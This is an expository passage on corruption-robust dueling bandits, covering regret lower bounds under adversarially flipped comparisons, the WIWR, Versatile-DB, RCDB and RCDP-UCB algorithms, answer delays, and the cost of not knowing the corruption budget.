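Agarwal and colleagues left open whether the factor 1/Δmin in their corruption term is unavoidable. For numerical rewards, the corresponding upper bound is of order KC, without that factor. They suspected comparisons might be harder because the existence of a Condorcet winner does not guarantee a consistent ranking of the other options. A comparison between two losing options then adds regret and may give no useful information about the winner. They also asked whether the factor would disappear if the options had a consistent ranking or if preferences came from quality scores through the logistic link.

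Saha and Gaillard answered both parts a year later, at least for average regret against a weak adversary. Their bound holds for every table with a Condorcet winner. The gaps and the number of options appear only in the terms that would be there without corruption, such as the sum of 4 log T/Δ over the losing options. Tables that come from quality scores with a single best option also have a Condorcet winner, so the bound covers the more restrictive case too. With ten options and a smallest gap of 0.01, the factor K²/Δmin is 10,000, and the factor in the newer bound is 2. (The older bound leaves out a constant and uses the full unit of regret, which is twice the halved one.)

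Part of the factor 1/Δmin in the older bound comes from how Agarwal and colleagues count regret in the early rounds. They let the algorithm make any mistake during about the first KC/Δmin rounds and count each of those rounds as a full unit of regret, although a round in which it picks an option with a gap of 0.01 adds far less.

The newer bound, by Saha and Gaillard, covers only the average regret over runs, whereas Agarwal and colleagues bound the regret of nearly every run, with a failure probability that the user can choose. For numerical rewards, Peter Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang proved that no algorithm can have optimal guarantees for nearly every run under both random and fully adversarial rewards. An algorithm that handles both must lose logarithmic factors. Saha and Gaillard note that this result extends to dueling bandits. Their algorithm aims at both settings, so a guarantee for nearly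 every run would have to be somewhat weaker.

With a strong adversary, a flip already adds regret of order K before the gap is considered. If every option has a quality score, the problem is linear with one feature per option, and the upper bound of Di and colleagues gives order KC/κ, which also has no 1/Δ factor. But the bound doesn't apply to tables with cycles, since quality scores can't produce a cycle.

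### What the factor 1/κ measures

The lower bound of Di and colleagues contains 1/κ because of a change of scale. They start with the ten worlds above, where the link function has slope 1. They then divide every feature vector by κ, which makes every quality score 1/κ times as large, and replace the link function σ(x) by σ(κx), which is 1/κ times as flat. The two changes cancel in the probabilities:

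σ(κ × (r(a)/κ − r(b)/κ)) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

The learner sees the same answers as before and makes the same picks. Its regret is 1/κ times as large because quality is now measured in smaller units. The table uses the example with ten options and a budget of 100.

| κ | Best option's quality | Length of each feature vector | Best option's chance of winning | Regret in 250 rounds, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
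| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 75% | 75 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 | 75% | 750 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 100 | 75% | 7,500 |

The learner's situation and the regret in win probability are the same in all three rows. The change of scale breaks the model's requirement that feature vectors have length at most 1. Enlarging the weights instead of the features satisfies this requirement, but then the limit B on the length of the weights has to be at least 1/(4κ). In both versions, the range of possible quality scores grows in proportion to 1/κ.

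The factor 1/κ doesn't depend on this stretching, though. We can keep the features at length 1, set B = 1 and use the link function σ(x) = 1/2 + κx with κ = 0.01. The best option has quality 1, the others have quality 0, and the best option wins 51% of the time. To hide this, the adversary has to reverse only one comparison in 100, so a budget of 100 protects the best option for about 10,000 comparisons. After 25,000 rounds, at least five of the ten options have been in fewer than 10,000 comparisons. If the best one is among them, the learner has spent more than 15,000 rounds on two worse options and lost 2 in each, which gives regret of about 30,000. The general formula is C(d − 4)/(2κ). (The number of comparisons that the budget covers is random, which changes the constant but not the order.)

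So for a flat link function, each flip can add regret of order d/κ if the game is long enough. When B = 1, the adversary needs about dC/(4κ) rounds to do this much damage, compared with dC/4 in the original proof.

In this example preferences are very unsure, since one point of quality moves the odds only from 50% to 51%. Each answer contains very little information about quality, so a single flip can outweigh a real difference over 100 comparisons. The factor 1/κ in the lower bound measures how little information the answers contain, and it comes from a case in which they are close to coin tosses.

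### Nearly certain preferences under the logistic link

With the logistic link, κ is small for the opposite reason. The slope is small only where one option is much better than the other and nearly always wins. For B = 3, quality differences can reach 6, so κ is about 0.0025 and 1/κ is about 405.

The ten-world construction can be repeated with this link. Let the best option have quality B = 3 and the others 0, so the best one wins 95% of the time. As before, the adversary replaces the results of 100 comparisons involving the best option with coin tosses. If the best option is still hidden after 250 rounds, the learner has compared two worse options in more than 150 of them, with a regret of 6 in each, so total regret is at least 900. In general, the construction gives a lower bound of BC(d − 4)/2, which is of order dBC. This bound includes B, the size of the possible mistake, but not the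 factor 1/κ.

The adversary can't do much better by choosing a different quality for the best option. To hide an option with quality q among options with quality 0, it has to flip an average fraction σ(q) − 1/2 of that option's comparisons with them, if it reverses only wins. The table shows what it can achieve with a budget of 100.

| Quality of the best option | Flips needed per comparison | Comparisons that 100 flips can hide | Loss per wrong pick | Product of the last two |
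|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 4,003 | 0.1 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 433 | 1 | 433 |
| 3 | 0.453 | 221 | 3 | 663 |

Each flip adds only 1.7 times as much regret when the best option's chance of winning rises from 52% to 95%. For still larger qualities, the adversary needs nearly half a flip per comparison, so the regret per flip grows in proportion to q. If we measure regret in win probability instead, a wrong pick adds exactly σ(q) − 1/2, which is also the number of flips needed per comparison, so the regret per flip doesn't depend on how sure the preference is.

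The upper bounds are much higher than this. Di and colleagues have two of them for the logistic link. Their general algorithm, RCDB, has a corruption term of order dC/κ. A version built for the logistic link, RCDB-S, has a larger corruption term, of order dBC/κ, but its clean term no longer contains 1/κ. For d = 10 and B = 3, and leaving out constants and logarithms, these are the amounts of regret per flip:

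| | Order | Regret per flip |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from the ten worlds | dB | 30 |
| Upper bound for RCDB | d/κ | about 4,050 |
| Upper bound for RCDB-S | dB/κ | about 12,200 |

The upper bound for RCDB-S exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1/κ, or 405, and the upper bound for RCDB exceeds it by 1/(κB), or 135. No learner can lose more than 4B = 12 in one round here, so an upper bound of 12,200 per flip is no better than this trivial limit once the adversary flips more than about one comparison in 1,000.

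Di and colleagues explain why the factor remains in their upper bound. A strong adversary can wait until the learner compares two options that are far apart, where the slope is close to κ, and flip the answer then, because such flips distort the learner's estimates the most. Suppose one option is better than another by 6 and so should lose about 2.5 comparisons in 1,000. If the adversary reverses 45 of its wins, the option loses about 47, as we would expect if it were better by only 3. To make two equal options look as if they differed by 3, the adversary would need about 450 flips in 1,000 comparisons.

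It's not clear that an adversary can use these distortions to cause regret. A wrong estimate matters only if it leads the learner to pick a worse option, and the learner can compare the doubtful options directly. The adversary would then have to hide the difference in those comparisons too, which takes the number of flips given in the table above. To achieve a factor of 1/κ, an attack would have to mislead the learner about good options through comparisons with much worse ones, and keep it from comparing the good ones directly. The proof by Di and colleagues doesn't include such an attack for the logistic link, so either the lower bound is too low or the algorithms can be improved.

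### When the answers also arrive late

In 2026, *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* added a further difficulty to the lower bound. In its setting, the answer to a comparison may arrive many rounds after the learner picked the pair. The delays are either random with an average of μ rounds, or chosen by an adversary that may add up to Λ rounds of delay in total. The adversary that flips answers again acts on the answers to the pairs that the learner played. The lower bound is of order

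(d√T + dC + D′)/κ

where D′ is dμ for random delays and √(dΛ) for adversarial ones. It covers only problems in which the learner knows all features before it chooses, although the algorithm in the same paper can also handle features that appear afterwards, such as how warm a delivered meal was. (The introduction gives the first term as √(dT), but the theorem has d√T.)

The corruption term is the same dC/κ as without delays, and the delay term is added to it, so in this bound a flip adds no more regret when answers are late. Delays could have made flips more harmful, because the learner has fewer answers while it waits and each false one has more influence on its estimates. A straightforward analysis of the algorithm gives a term in which C is multiplied by the delay. The paper avoids this term by having the learner set a comparison's weight when it picks the pair, before the answer arrives.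 Its upper bound, which leaves out κ, is of order d(√T + C + D), where D is μ for random delays and √Λ for adversarial ones.

With ten features, a corruption budget of 25 and an adversary whose delays total 10,000 rounds, the corruption term dC is 250. The delay adds about 316 to the lower bound and 1,000 to the upper bound, ignoring constants and the factor 1/κ. These delay terms differ by a factor of √d, and the paper lists closing this gap as an open problem. If the delays are random and average 100 rounds, the delay term is 1,000 in both bounds.

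The delay terms need more caution than the corruption term. The simplest effect of a delay of μ rounds is that the learner plays its first μ rounds without any answers, which adds regret of order μ, not dμ. An adversary with a total delay Λ of 10,000 rounds could hold back roughly the first 140 answers until round 140, which adds regret of order √Λ, not √(dΛ). The factors of d and √d in the lower bound must come from some other effect.

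The theorem also covers delays for which its bound is impossible, because it requires only that μ is less than T and Λ is at most T². If the slope of the link function is at least κ over the whole range of quality differences, that range extends at most 1/(2κ) on either side of zero, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Regret, in the paper's halved unit, is therefore at most T/(2κ). With d = 100, T = 10,000 and an average delay of 5,000 rounds, the delay term is 500,000/κ, while the largest possible regret is 5,000/κ. The excess grows with d, so a constant factor can't remove it. The delay terms can hold only where dμ and √(dΛ) are at most of order T, just as the corruption term requires dC to be at most T.

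## Which algorithms come close to these limits, and how?

Two algorithms come close to the lower bounds. Versatile-DB works on a fixed table of options against a weak adversary, and flips add at most 2C to its average regret, about four times the lower bound from the two-world proof. RCDB works on options with features against a strong adversary, and its regret matches the lower bound, (d√T + dC)/κ, up to logarithmic factors. An older algorithm, WIWR, has a corruption term K²/Δmin times the lower bound, but its design shows most clearly how a learner can avoid the flipped comparisons.

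### WIWR: a champion and random challengers

Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm, Winner Isolation With Recourse (WIWR), keeps a current champion as its best guess at the Condorcet winner. In every round, it compares the champion with a challenger drawn at random. It also tallies wins and losses for each pair over the whole game. When a challenger pulls ahead of the champion in their tally, it becomes the new champion.

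WIWR draws each challenger with probability proportional to the inverse square of its estimated gap, so an option with an estimated gap of 0.1 is drawn sixteen times as often as one with a gap of 0.4. Each option therefore gets about as many comparisons as are needed to detect its gap, and checking an option with gap Δ adds regret of order 1/Δ.

The algorithm repeats this check in blocks of rounds called epochs. At the end of each epoch, it re-estimates every gap from that epoch's answers, subtracting a safety margin of one eighth of the previous estimate. The smallest gap it tries to resolve halves each epoch, so each epoch is about four times as long as the one before. A game of T rounds therefore has about log T epochs. Without flips, the regret for each losing option is of order log T/Δ, up to a smaller logarithmic factor, plus a term that does not grow with T.

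No option ever drops out, because even one with a terrible record has an estimated gap of at most one half and so still gets its share of comparisons in every epoch. If an adversary uses its flips early to make the best option look bad, that option still faces the champion in later comparisons and can regain its place. The standard algorithms that Agarwal and colleagues broke with a few flips don't give the best option this chance to recover.

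Because WIWR draws challengers at random, most of a weak adversary's flips fall on pairings that are not played. Suppose an epoch has 100,000 rounds and WIWR draws some option in 1% of them, which gives 1,000 comparisons with the champion. A weak adversary knows the champion but not the next challenger. If it reverses the result of this option's pairing with the champion in 1,000 rounds, the learner sees only about ten of the reversed results, and the option's observed win rate moves by about one percentage point. In general, a weak adversary's flips shift an option's estimated win rate by about the number of flips divided by the length of the epoch, however rarely WIWR draws the option.

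Each gap estimate uses only one epoch's answers, so a flipped answer distorts the estimate for its own epoch and then its effect fades. The epochs also grow, so the same number of flips shifts later estimates very little. Once an epoch has at least 2C₁/Δmin rounds, where C₁ counts the flips that involve the Condorcet winner, the flips can no longer cancel out the best option's advantage. Agarwal and colleagues accept the regret from all earlier rounds as a loss.

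### Where the factor K²/Δmin comes from

After those early rounds, the direct effect of the flips on the estimated gaps adds only order C₁ regret. Most of the corruption term comes from rounds where WIWR has the wrong champion.

The tally between the best option and a rival includes every comparison since the start, so flips can leave it favoring the rival for a while. Agarwal and colleagues show that flips can make the best option lose the championship, or fail to win it, at most about 4C₁/Δmin times. Each time, WIWR has to draw the best option again before the mistake can end. The best option has the smallest estimated gap by then, so WIWR draws it with probability at least 1/K, and the wait lasts about K rounds. With ten options, a smallest gap of 0.1 and 100 flips, this can happen up to 4,000 times, for a total of 40,000 rounds with the wrong champion, before logarithmic factors.

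A wrong champion also distorts the gap estimates, because WIWR measures each option against the current champion. The proof treats each round with the wrong champion as if an adversary had corrupted it. The distorted estimates lead WIWR to draw bad options too often, and each such round can add a constant amount of regret for each of the K options. In the example, 40,000 rounds times ten options gives 400,000, which is 4K²C₁/Δmin.

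Flips between two losing options do not enter the bound for the same reason. They can change which of the two is champion, but the proof already counts every round with a losing champion as spoiled. Whether the best option becomes champion depends only on its own tallies, which these flips do not change.

The factor K²/Δmin is 1,000 in the example, so the guarantee becomes useless once the adversary flips about one comparison in 1,000. The constants are also large, since WIWR multiplies the number of comparisons per option by 2304 times a logarithm, or about 32,000 with ten options, a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure. The first epoch starts from an estimated gap of one half for every option, so it would last about 1.3 million rounds. In a game of a million rounds, WIWR would therefore draw all ten options equally often throughout. If every losing option has a gap of 0.1, the challengers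 alone would add about 90,000 to regret in that game. The bound describes how regret grows in very long games. In a shorter game, a user would have to choose a smaller constant, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Versatile-DB: two learners that play each other

Saha and Gaillard replace the champion and the tallies with two ordinary bandit learners. Each learner picks one option per round, and the dueling bandit compares the two picks. The learner whose option loses records a loss of 1, and the other records 0. Each learner needs only its own picks and losses.

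The two learners' regrets add up to the dueling bandit's regret because exactly one of them loses in each round. Suppose the first picks an option with a gap of 0.1 and the second picks one with a gap of 0.3. Their losses sum to 1. If each had instead played the Condorcet winner against the other's actual pick, the first would have lost with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.4, a total of 0.6. The difference, 0.4, is the sum of the two gaps. Saha and Gaillard halve this sum, so in their unit the dueling bandit's regret is exactly the average of the two learners' regrets. Any guarantee for an ordinary bandit learner therefore carries over if it holds for losses that change over time, since each learner's losses depend on what the other picks.

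This proviso rules out algorithms that assume fixed odds. Earlier work had used the reduction only for the worst case, or for tables in which each option has its own quality score. Saha and Gaillard combine it with an algorithm by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin that handles fixed odds and adversarial losses equally well. Each learner adds up an estimated loss for every option and draws options with high totals less often, but never with probability zero. It observes only the loss of the option it drew, so it divides that loss by the probability of the draw to keep the estimates correct on average.

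The algorithm needs a weak adversary because it divides each loss by the probability of drawing that option. If that probability is 1/50, a false loss adds 50 to the option's total. A weak adversary can't tell when the draw will happen, so it needs 50 flips on average to add 50, or about 1 per flip. A strong adversary can wait for the draw and add 50 with a single flip.

### How the regret bounds itself

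For any sequence of preference tables, Versatile-DB has average regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1. For a fixed table with a Condorcet winner, and flips that involve the winner adding up to at most C, Saha and Gaillard prove that the average regret is at most

Σ (4 log T + 12)/Δk + 4 log T + 1/Δmin + (3/2)√K + 8 + 2C

where the sum runs over the losing options k. With ten options, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, everything except the last term comes to about 6,100. An adversary with 100 flips adds 200, and no learner can lose more than 100,000 here.

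The flips simply add to the bound because of an argument called self-bounding, which uses the regret to limit itself. Let p be the probability that a learner draws losing option k in round t. Leaving out constants, the analysis of the underlying algorithm shows that the regret R is at most the sum A of √(p/t) over all rounds and losing options. The regret is also large whenever the learners draw bad options often, since each draw of option k adds Δk. If flips can hide at most C of this, then R is at least B − C, where B is the sum of pΔk over the same rounds and options. Putting the two together gives

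R = 2R − R ≤ 2A − B + C

In 2A − B, one option in one round contributes 2√(p/t) − pΔk, which is at most 1/(Δk t), reached when p is 1/(Δk²t). Summing over T rounds gives about log T/Δk. So R is at most the sum of log T/Δk over the losing options, plus C. The gap does not multiply C because the flips affect the bound only through the amount of regret they can hide.

The bound contains 2C instead of C because Versatile-DB receives only the corrupted answers. The argument therefore first bounds the regret measured with the corrupted preferences. Flips can change the total regret by at most C, so switching from the true to the corrupted preferences adds C to the bound, and switching back adds another C.

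Saha and Gaillard remark that a bound by Zimmert and Seldin for ordinary bandits looks better than theirs when C is large. However, that bound is on regret measured by the corrupted preferences, and converting it to regret under the true preferences adds C again. It has the form S + √(C·S), where S is the sum of log T/Δk. In the example S is about 1,240, so before that conversion 10,000 flips would add about 3,500 instead of 20,000, ignoring constants.

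In the halved unit, the two-world proof with fair-coin answers gives a lower bound of C/2 on regret, and the upper bound contains a term of 2C, which is four times as large. The part of the upper bound that does not depend on flips is also near its limit. It contains 4 log T/Δ for each losing option, while the lower bound is roughly log T/(4Δ) when the gap Δ is small and comparing an option with the winner rules it out with the least regret.

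Saha and Gaillard also ran Versatile-DB on two problems with ten options, reversing each answer with probability 20% or 40%. They report that it did best among five algorithms over 20 runs, although regret rose sharply for all of them as the share of reversed answers grew. These tests provide little evidence about the bound, because random reversals shrink every gap but leave the better option ahead, whereas an adversary would target the winner. With 40% of the answers reversed, the term 2C also exceeds the largest possible regret. The comparison did not include WIWR.

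### RCDB: less weight on answers that would change more

Random picks can't protect against a strong adversary, so Di and colleagues' algorithm, Robust Contextual Dueling Bandit (RCDB), instead limits how much any one answer can change its estimates. It requires the values of the budget C, the slope κ and the limit B on the length of the weights.

RCDB estimates the hidden quality weights by maximum likelihood, which means that it looks for the weights under which the observed answers are most probable. Ordinary maximum likelihood treats every answer alike. RCDB gives the answer from round i its own weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and solves

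λθ + Σ wᵢ [σ(φᵢ·θ) − oᵢ] φᵢ = 0

Here θ is the list of estimated quality weights, φᵢ is the difference between the two options' features, and oᵢ is 1 if the first option won and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the gap between the predicted and the reported result. The small number λ keeps the estimates stable when there are few answers.

The weight depends on how uncertain the learner is about the comparison. RCDB keeps a matrix Σ = λI + κ Σ wᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ, which records how much it has learned in each direction, and defines the uncertainty of a comparison with feature difference φ as √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). The uncertainty is large if the learner has rarely compared similar pairs and falls as such answers accumulate. The weight is

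w = min(1, α/uncertainty)

where α is a threshold. An answer about an unfamiliar comparison moves the estimates most, so a false one does most harm there. The learner can't tell which answers are false, so it discounts every answer in proportion to the harm it could do. He and colleagues used a similar weight for numerical rewards.

For example, let d = 10, κ = 0.1, B = 1 and C = 100, which gives α = 0.1 by the formula below. Suppose the learner keeps comparing two options whose feature difference has length 1 and is orthogonal to the feature differences in its other comparisons. The table shows how the weight changes.

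| Comparisons so far | Uncertainty | Weight of the next answer | Weight × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 800 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1,800 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

The last column shows the most that a flipped answer can add to the estimation error. Without the weights, flipping the first answer could add as much as 1, ten times as much. The weights also reduce the influence of uncorrupted answers, and the learner needs about 1,800 comparisons before it gives an answer full weight.

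### Why the budget drops out of the error

RCDB's guarantee rests on a number β, called the confidence radius. With high probability, the estimated quality difference of any pair is off by at most β times that pair's uncertainty. Di and colleagues show that it is enough to set

β = √λ·B + αC + √(d log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ)

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. The last term is the error that random answers cause even without an adversary. The middle term comes from the flips, since each one adds at most α and there are at most C of them.

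Di and colleagues choose λ = 1/B² and α = √d/(C√κ). Then αC equals √(d/κ) for any flip budget C, which is no larger than the random error the learner must allow for anyway. With d = 10 and κ = 0.1, αC is 10. Doubling the budget from 100 to 200 flips halves α to 0.05, so αC stays at 10. Over a million rounds, with a 5% chance of failure, β is about 53, of which flips account for 10.

β cannot depend on the corruption budget C, because β multiplies the part of the regret that grows with T. If β grew with C, the regret would contain a C√T term. An earlier algorithm by Zhao, Zhou and Gu for numerical rewards has such a term, of order dC√T, according to the comparison of known bounds by Di and colleagues. With 1,000 flips and a million rounds, C√T is a million, while C + √T is 2,000.

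### Picking pairs and adding up the regret

In each round, RCDB scores every pair of options and picks the one with the highest score:

score(a, b) = estimated quality of a + estimated quality of b + β × uncertainty of comparing a with b

Suppose the estimates are 1.0 for option A and 0.9 for option B. Comparing A with itself scores 2.0, with no bonus because there is no uncertainty. Comparing A with B scores 1.9 plus the bonus. So RCDB compares A with B as long as the bonus exceeds 0.1. After that it compares A with itself, which adds no regret if A is the best option. With k options and d features, finding the highest-scoring pair takes on the order of k²d² steps per round, which is slow when there are thousands of options.

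Under this rule, the chosen pair scores at least as high as the best option paired with either of the two picks. Since the bonus covers the estimation error, the regret in a round is at most 2β times the uncertainty of the chosen pair. If a round has high regret, the learner was therefore very unsure about that comparison, and the answer reduces the uncertainty.

The last step is to add up the uncertainties. Each answer shrinks the uncertainty in its own direction, so the weighted sum of the squared uncertainties is at most of order d/κ times a logarithm of T. Di and colleagues then split the rounds by weight.

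In the rounds with full weight, the squares of the uncertainties sum to order d/κ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties sum to at most order √(T·d/κ). Multiplying by β, which is of order √(d/κ), gives order d√T/κ.

In rounds with a weight w below 1, w is exactly α/uncertainty, so the uncertainty equals w × uncertainty²/α. The sum of the uncertainties over these rounds is therefore at most order d/(ακ). Multiplying by β gives (β/α) × d/κ, and β/α is C apart from logarithms, because α was chosen to make αC match β. In total, the flips add at most order dC/κ to the regret, an amount that grows with T only through logarithms.

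The upper bound, (d√T + dC)/κ, has the same order as the lower bound for general link functions but is much larger. With d = 10, κ = 0.1, B = 1 and a million rounds, the constants and logarithms in the proof make the corruption term about 30,000 per flip. The ten-world construction, with a linear link function of the same slope, forces regret of about 30 per flip. With 100 flips, the full upper bound is about 11 million, although regret in that game cannot exceed 4 million. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only after roughly ten million rounds.

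Di and colleagues also tested RCDB on synthetic data with several kinds of flips, and report that it outperformed the leading dueling bandit algorithms.

### RCDB-S and the local slope

RCDB counts the information in every answer as if the link function had its smallest slope, κ. For the logistic link, this is a large underestimate for most of a good learner's comparisons, because they are between nearly equal options, where the slope is close to 1/4. For B = 3, κ is about 0.0025, so RCDB counts only about a hundredth of the information in such an answer.

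RCDB-S, the version for the logistic link, replaces κ with an estimate of the slope at the pair it compares. The true quality difference is unknown, but it is at most the estimated difference plus β times the uncertainty. The logistic curve flattens as the difference grows, so the slope at this upper bound is no greater than the true slope. RCDB-S uses this slope, or κ if that is larger, in a second matrix that determines the bonus for picking pairs. If the upper bound is 1, the slope is 0.197, about 80 times κ. The weights on the answers still come from the old matrix with κ.

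The proof has to show that rounds with a small slope are rare, and it uses the regret to limit itself, much as the proof for Versatile-DB does. The slope is small only if the two options are far apart in quality or the learner is still very unsure. If they are far apart, at least one of them is much worse than the best option, so the round adds a lot of regret. The quality differences between the picks, summed over the game, can never exceed the total regret R. This leads to an inequality of the form R ≤ a√R + b, which implies R ≤ a² + 2b. The result is a regret of order

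dB^1.5·√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ)

The √T term no longer contains κ. For d = 10 and B = 3, its coefficient falls from about 4,050 to about 52.

The last term doesn't grow with T or C, but with the same numbers it is about 150 million, again leaving out constants and logarithms. Di and colleagues attribute it to a warm-up period in which the learner still picks options far from the best. Because of this term, the bound for RCDB-S is smaller than the bound for RCDB only after about 1.4 billion rounds, and even later once the constants in the proof are included. Both are upper bounds, so RCDB-S may not perform worse in shorter games, but the proof doesn't show that it performs better there.

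The corruption term keeps its factor 1/κ, and gains a factor B, because the discounted rounds still depend on the old matrix.

### The same weights with late answers

RCDP-UCB, the algorithm from *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, extends RCDB's weighting to late answers. It treats a missing answer like a possible flip and sets the threshold α to √d/(C + D), where D measures the delays. With ten features, 25 flips and D = 100, α is about 0.025, a fifth of its value with flips alone, so the algorithm weights every answer more cautiously.

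RCDP-UCB also simplifies the choice of pairs. It first picks the option with the highest estimated quality, then the one with the highest estimated quality plus a bonus for the uncertainty of comparing it with the first pick. With 1,000 options, it computes about 2,000 scores per round, while RCDB considers about 500,000 pairs.

The paper compares RCDP-UCB with RCDB and three algorithms that have no defence against flips. The simulations use ten options, ten features that the learner knows in advance, the logistic link and a budget of 25 flips. The adversary prefers flipping an answer to delaying it. Delays are either random, averaging 100 rounds, or chosen by the adversary, totalling 10,000 rounds. Averaged over ten runs, RCDP-UCB had lower regret than RCDB under both kinds of delay. These comparisons combine flips with delays, so they don't establish that RCDP-UCB copes better with flips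 alone. The corruption terms give no reason to expect that either, since both are of order dC.

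## What does a learner lose by not knowing how many comparisons are flipped?

RCDB needs the corruption budget C as an input, but in practice a learner doesn't know how many comparisons an adversary will flip. It can do nearly as well without this number against a weak adversary, but not against a strong one. A learner with low regret on clean comparisons decides after few comparisons, so a few flips can mislead it for the whole game. To withstand more flips, it must have higher regret even when no comparisons are flipped.

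### Two thousand flips in a million rounds

Suppose a learner compares two options until one is 2,000 wins ahead, then plays the leader against itself for the rest of a million rounds. The gap Δ is 0.1, so without flips the better option wins 60% of comparisons. Its lead grows by 0.2 per comparison on average and reaches 2,000 after about 10,000 comparisons. Each comparison adds 0.1 to regret, for a total of about 1,000.

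The adversary from the two-world proof flips an average of 0.2 answers per comparison to make the better option look like the worse one. After about 10,000 comparisons and 2,000 flips, the learner settles on the worse option and loses 0.2 in each of the remaining 990,000 rounds. Its regret is about 199,000 out of a possible 200,000, although the adversary flipped answers in only 0.2% of rounds.

Any learner with low regret when there are no flips has this problem. Let R be its average regret in that case. Each comparison between the two options adds Δ to regret, so the learner makes at most R/Δ of them on average. Making the worse option look better takes an average of 2Δ flips per comparison, or at most 2R in total. The learner then behaves as it would if the better option really were worse, and its regret over T rounds is 2ΔT − R. This regret grows in proportion to T, while the number of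 flips depends on T only through R.

The figure of 2R flips is an average. If the budget is a hard limit, Markov's inequality shows that 4R flips are enough for the whole game with probability at least 1/2, so the average regret is still at least ΔT − R, or 99,000 in the example.

Each flip in the example adds about 100 units of regret, whereas the two-world proof gave about one. That proof covers every learner, including one that knows C. A learner that knows the adversary has 2,000 flips can wait for a lead of 4,000, because each flip moves the lead by only two. Its regret is about 2,000 without flips and at most about 4,000 with them, compared with 199,000 for the learner that doesn't know C.

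### Algorithms built for clean comparisons

The learner above is already cautious. A learner close to the regret lower bound that Komiyama and colleagues give for uncorrupted comparisons has regret of about 70 in this game, so about 140 flips are enough to mislead it throughout.

Agarwal and colleagues defeated four standard algorithms with few flips. Two of them, Interleaved Filter and Beat the Mean, permanently remove an option once it looks worse than another with enough confidence, which takes on the order of log T/Δ² comparisons. The adversary corrupts comparisons only during that period, using on the order of log T/Δ flips. The algorithm then removes the better option, so it continues to incur regret after the flips stop.

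The other two algorithms, RUCB and RMED, never remove an option. They keep comparing the two options occasionally, so the adversary has to keep flipping results for the whole game. But both make only about log T/Δ² of these comparisons in total, so the number of flips is again of order log T/Δ.

All four attacks work even for a weak adversary. RUCB and RMED choose each pair by a fixed rule based on past answers, so the adversary can work out the next pair in advance. A weak adversary can therefore do as much harm as a strong one to a learner that doesn't randomize.

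### A limit for every algorithm

He and colleagues prove a general version for linear bandits with numerical rewards. Take any algorithm whose average regret is at most R on every clean problem with d features. A strong adversary with a budget of order R/d can then force average regret of order T on some problem. The lowest possible worst-case clean regret is of order d√T, so an algorithm that achieves it fails at a budget of order √T. (If its clean regret is larger by a logarithmic factor, the budget in the theorem is larger by the same factor.)

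The number of features, d, appears in the lower bound because the adversary can pick the option that the learner tries least. In the proof, the learner has d options, one of which is clearly best. The learner's regret limits how often it can try the others, and at least one of them gets no more than an equal share of those tries. In a second problem, that option is the best of all, and the adversary lowers its reward whenever the learner picks it.

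This theorem concerns numerical rewards, but Di and colleagues cite it when they discuss comparisons, and its argument carries over. Let option 1 have quality 1/8 and nine other options quality 0, with the link function σ(x) = 1/2 + x. Suppose the learner's clean regret over a million rounds is 10,000, which is d√T. Each pick of a worse option adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 80,000 such picks, and at least one of the nine options gets fewer than 8,900 of them.

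If that neglected option instead has a quality of 1/4, it is the best option. It should then win 62.5% of its comparisons with option 1 and 75% of those with the others, and the adversary has to reduce these rates to 37.5% and 50%. Both reductions take one flip per four comparisons, or about 2,200 flips in total. The learner keeps playing option 1 and loses 1/4 per round, for a regret of almost 250,000.

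In general, the adversary needs about 2R/(d − 1) flips on average, or about 2√T when R is d√T. A flatter link function doesn't change this. If its slope is κ, faking each comparison takes κ times as many flips, but the best possible clean regret is 1/κ times as large, so the adversary has to fake more comparisons.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) contains a similar result for ordinary bandits with K options. Without knowing C, no algorithm can guarantee regret of the form polylog(T) + C^α against a strong adversary, for any power α. Such an algorithm's regret without corruption would be polylogarithmic in T, so by the two-option argument a similarly small number of flips would defeat it.

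### Choosing how many flips to tolerate

A learner that doesn't know C can still choose how many flips to withstand. In the two-option example, it does this by choosing how large a lead to wait for. The table shows the results for a million rounds and a gap of 0.1. The last column assumes the adversary flips every win of the better option from the start, which is quicker than making the worse option appear to win 60% of comparisons.

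| Lead required | Flips it withstands | Regret without flips | Largest average regret with that many flips | Flips that defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 | about 120 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | about 1,200 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | about 12,000 |

Once the adversary has enough flips to defeat the learner, regret jumps to about 200,000 in every row. A learner that can withstand ten times as many flips has ten times as much regret when no comparisons are flipped.

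Di and colleagues likewise replace the unknown budget C in RCDB's settings with a tolerance threshold C̄, following He and colleagues, who did this for numerical rewards. If the adversary makes at most C̄ flips, regret is of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ up to logarithms. If it makes more, the only guarantee is that regret is at most of order T, which is true of every algorithm.

The natural choice for the threshold is C̄ = √T. The two terms of the bound are then equal, so RCDB keeps the rate it has without flips as long as there are at most √T of them, which is 1,000 in a million rounds. It does this by giving answers less weight. With ten features, κ = 0.1 and B = 1, raising the threshold from 100 to 1,000 lowers the weight parameter α from 0.1 to 0.01. The same comparison must then be answered about 198,000 times before the next answer gets full weight, up from 1,800.

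A higher threshold protects against more flips, but it raises the regret bound even if no flips occur. At C̄ = 10√T, the bound is about 5.5 times as large as at √T. The last section showed that a learner able to withstand C̄ flips must have clean regret of order dC̄/κ on some problem, so no algorithm can avoid this increase altogether. RCDB therefore achieves the best possible trade-off up to constants and logarithms. He et al. draw the same conclusion for their algorithm, and note that one with higher clean regret, such as T^0.75, may keep its regret sublinear with more than √T flips.

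The learner also has to set the threshold before the game starts and has no sure way to tell whether the adversary has exceeded it. In the two-world proof, the answers in the corrupted world look exactly like clean ones.

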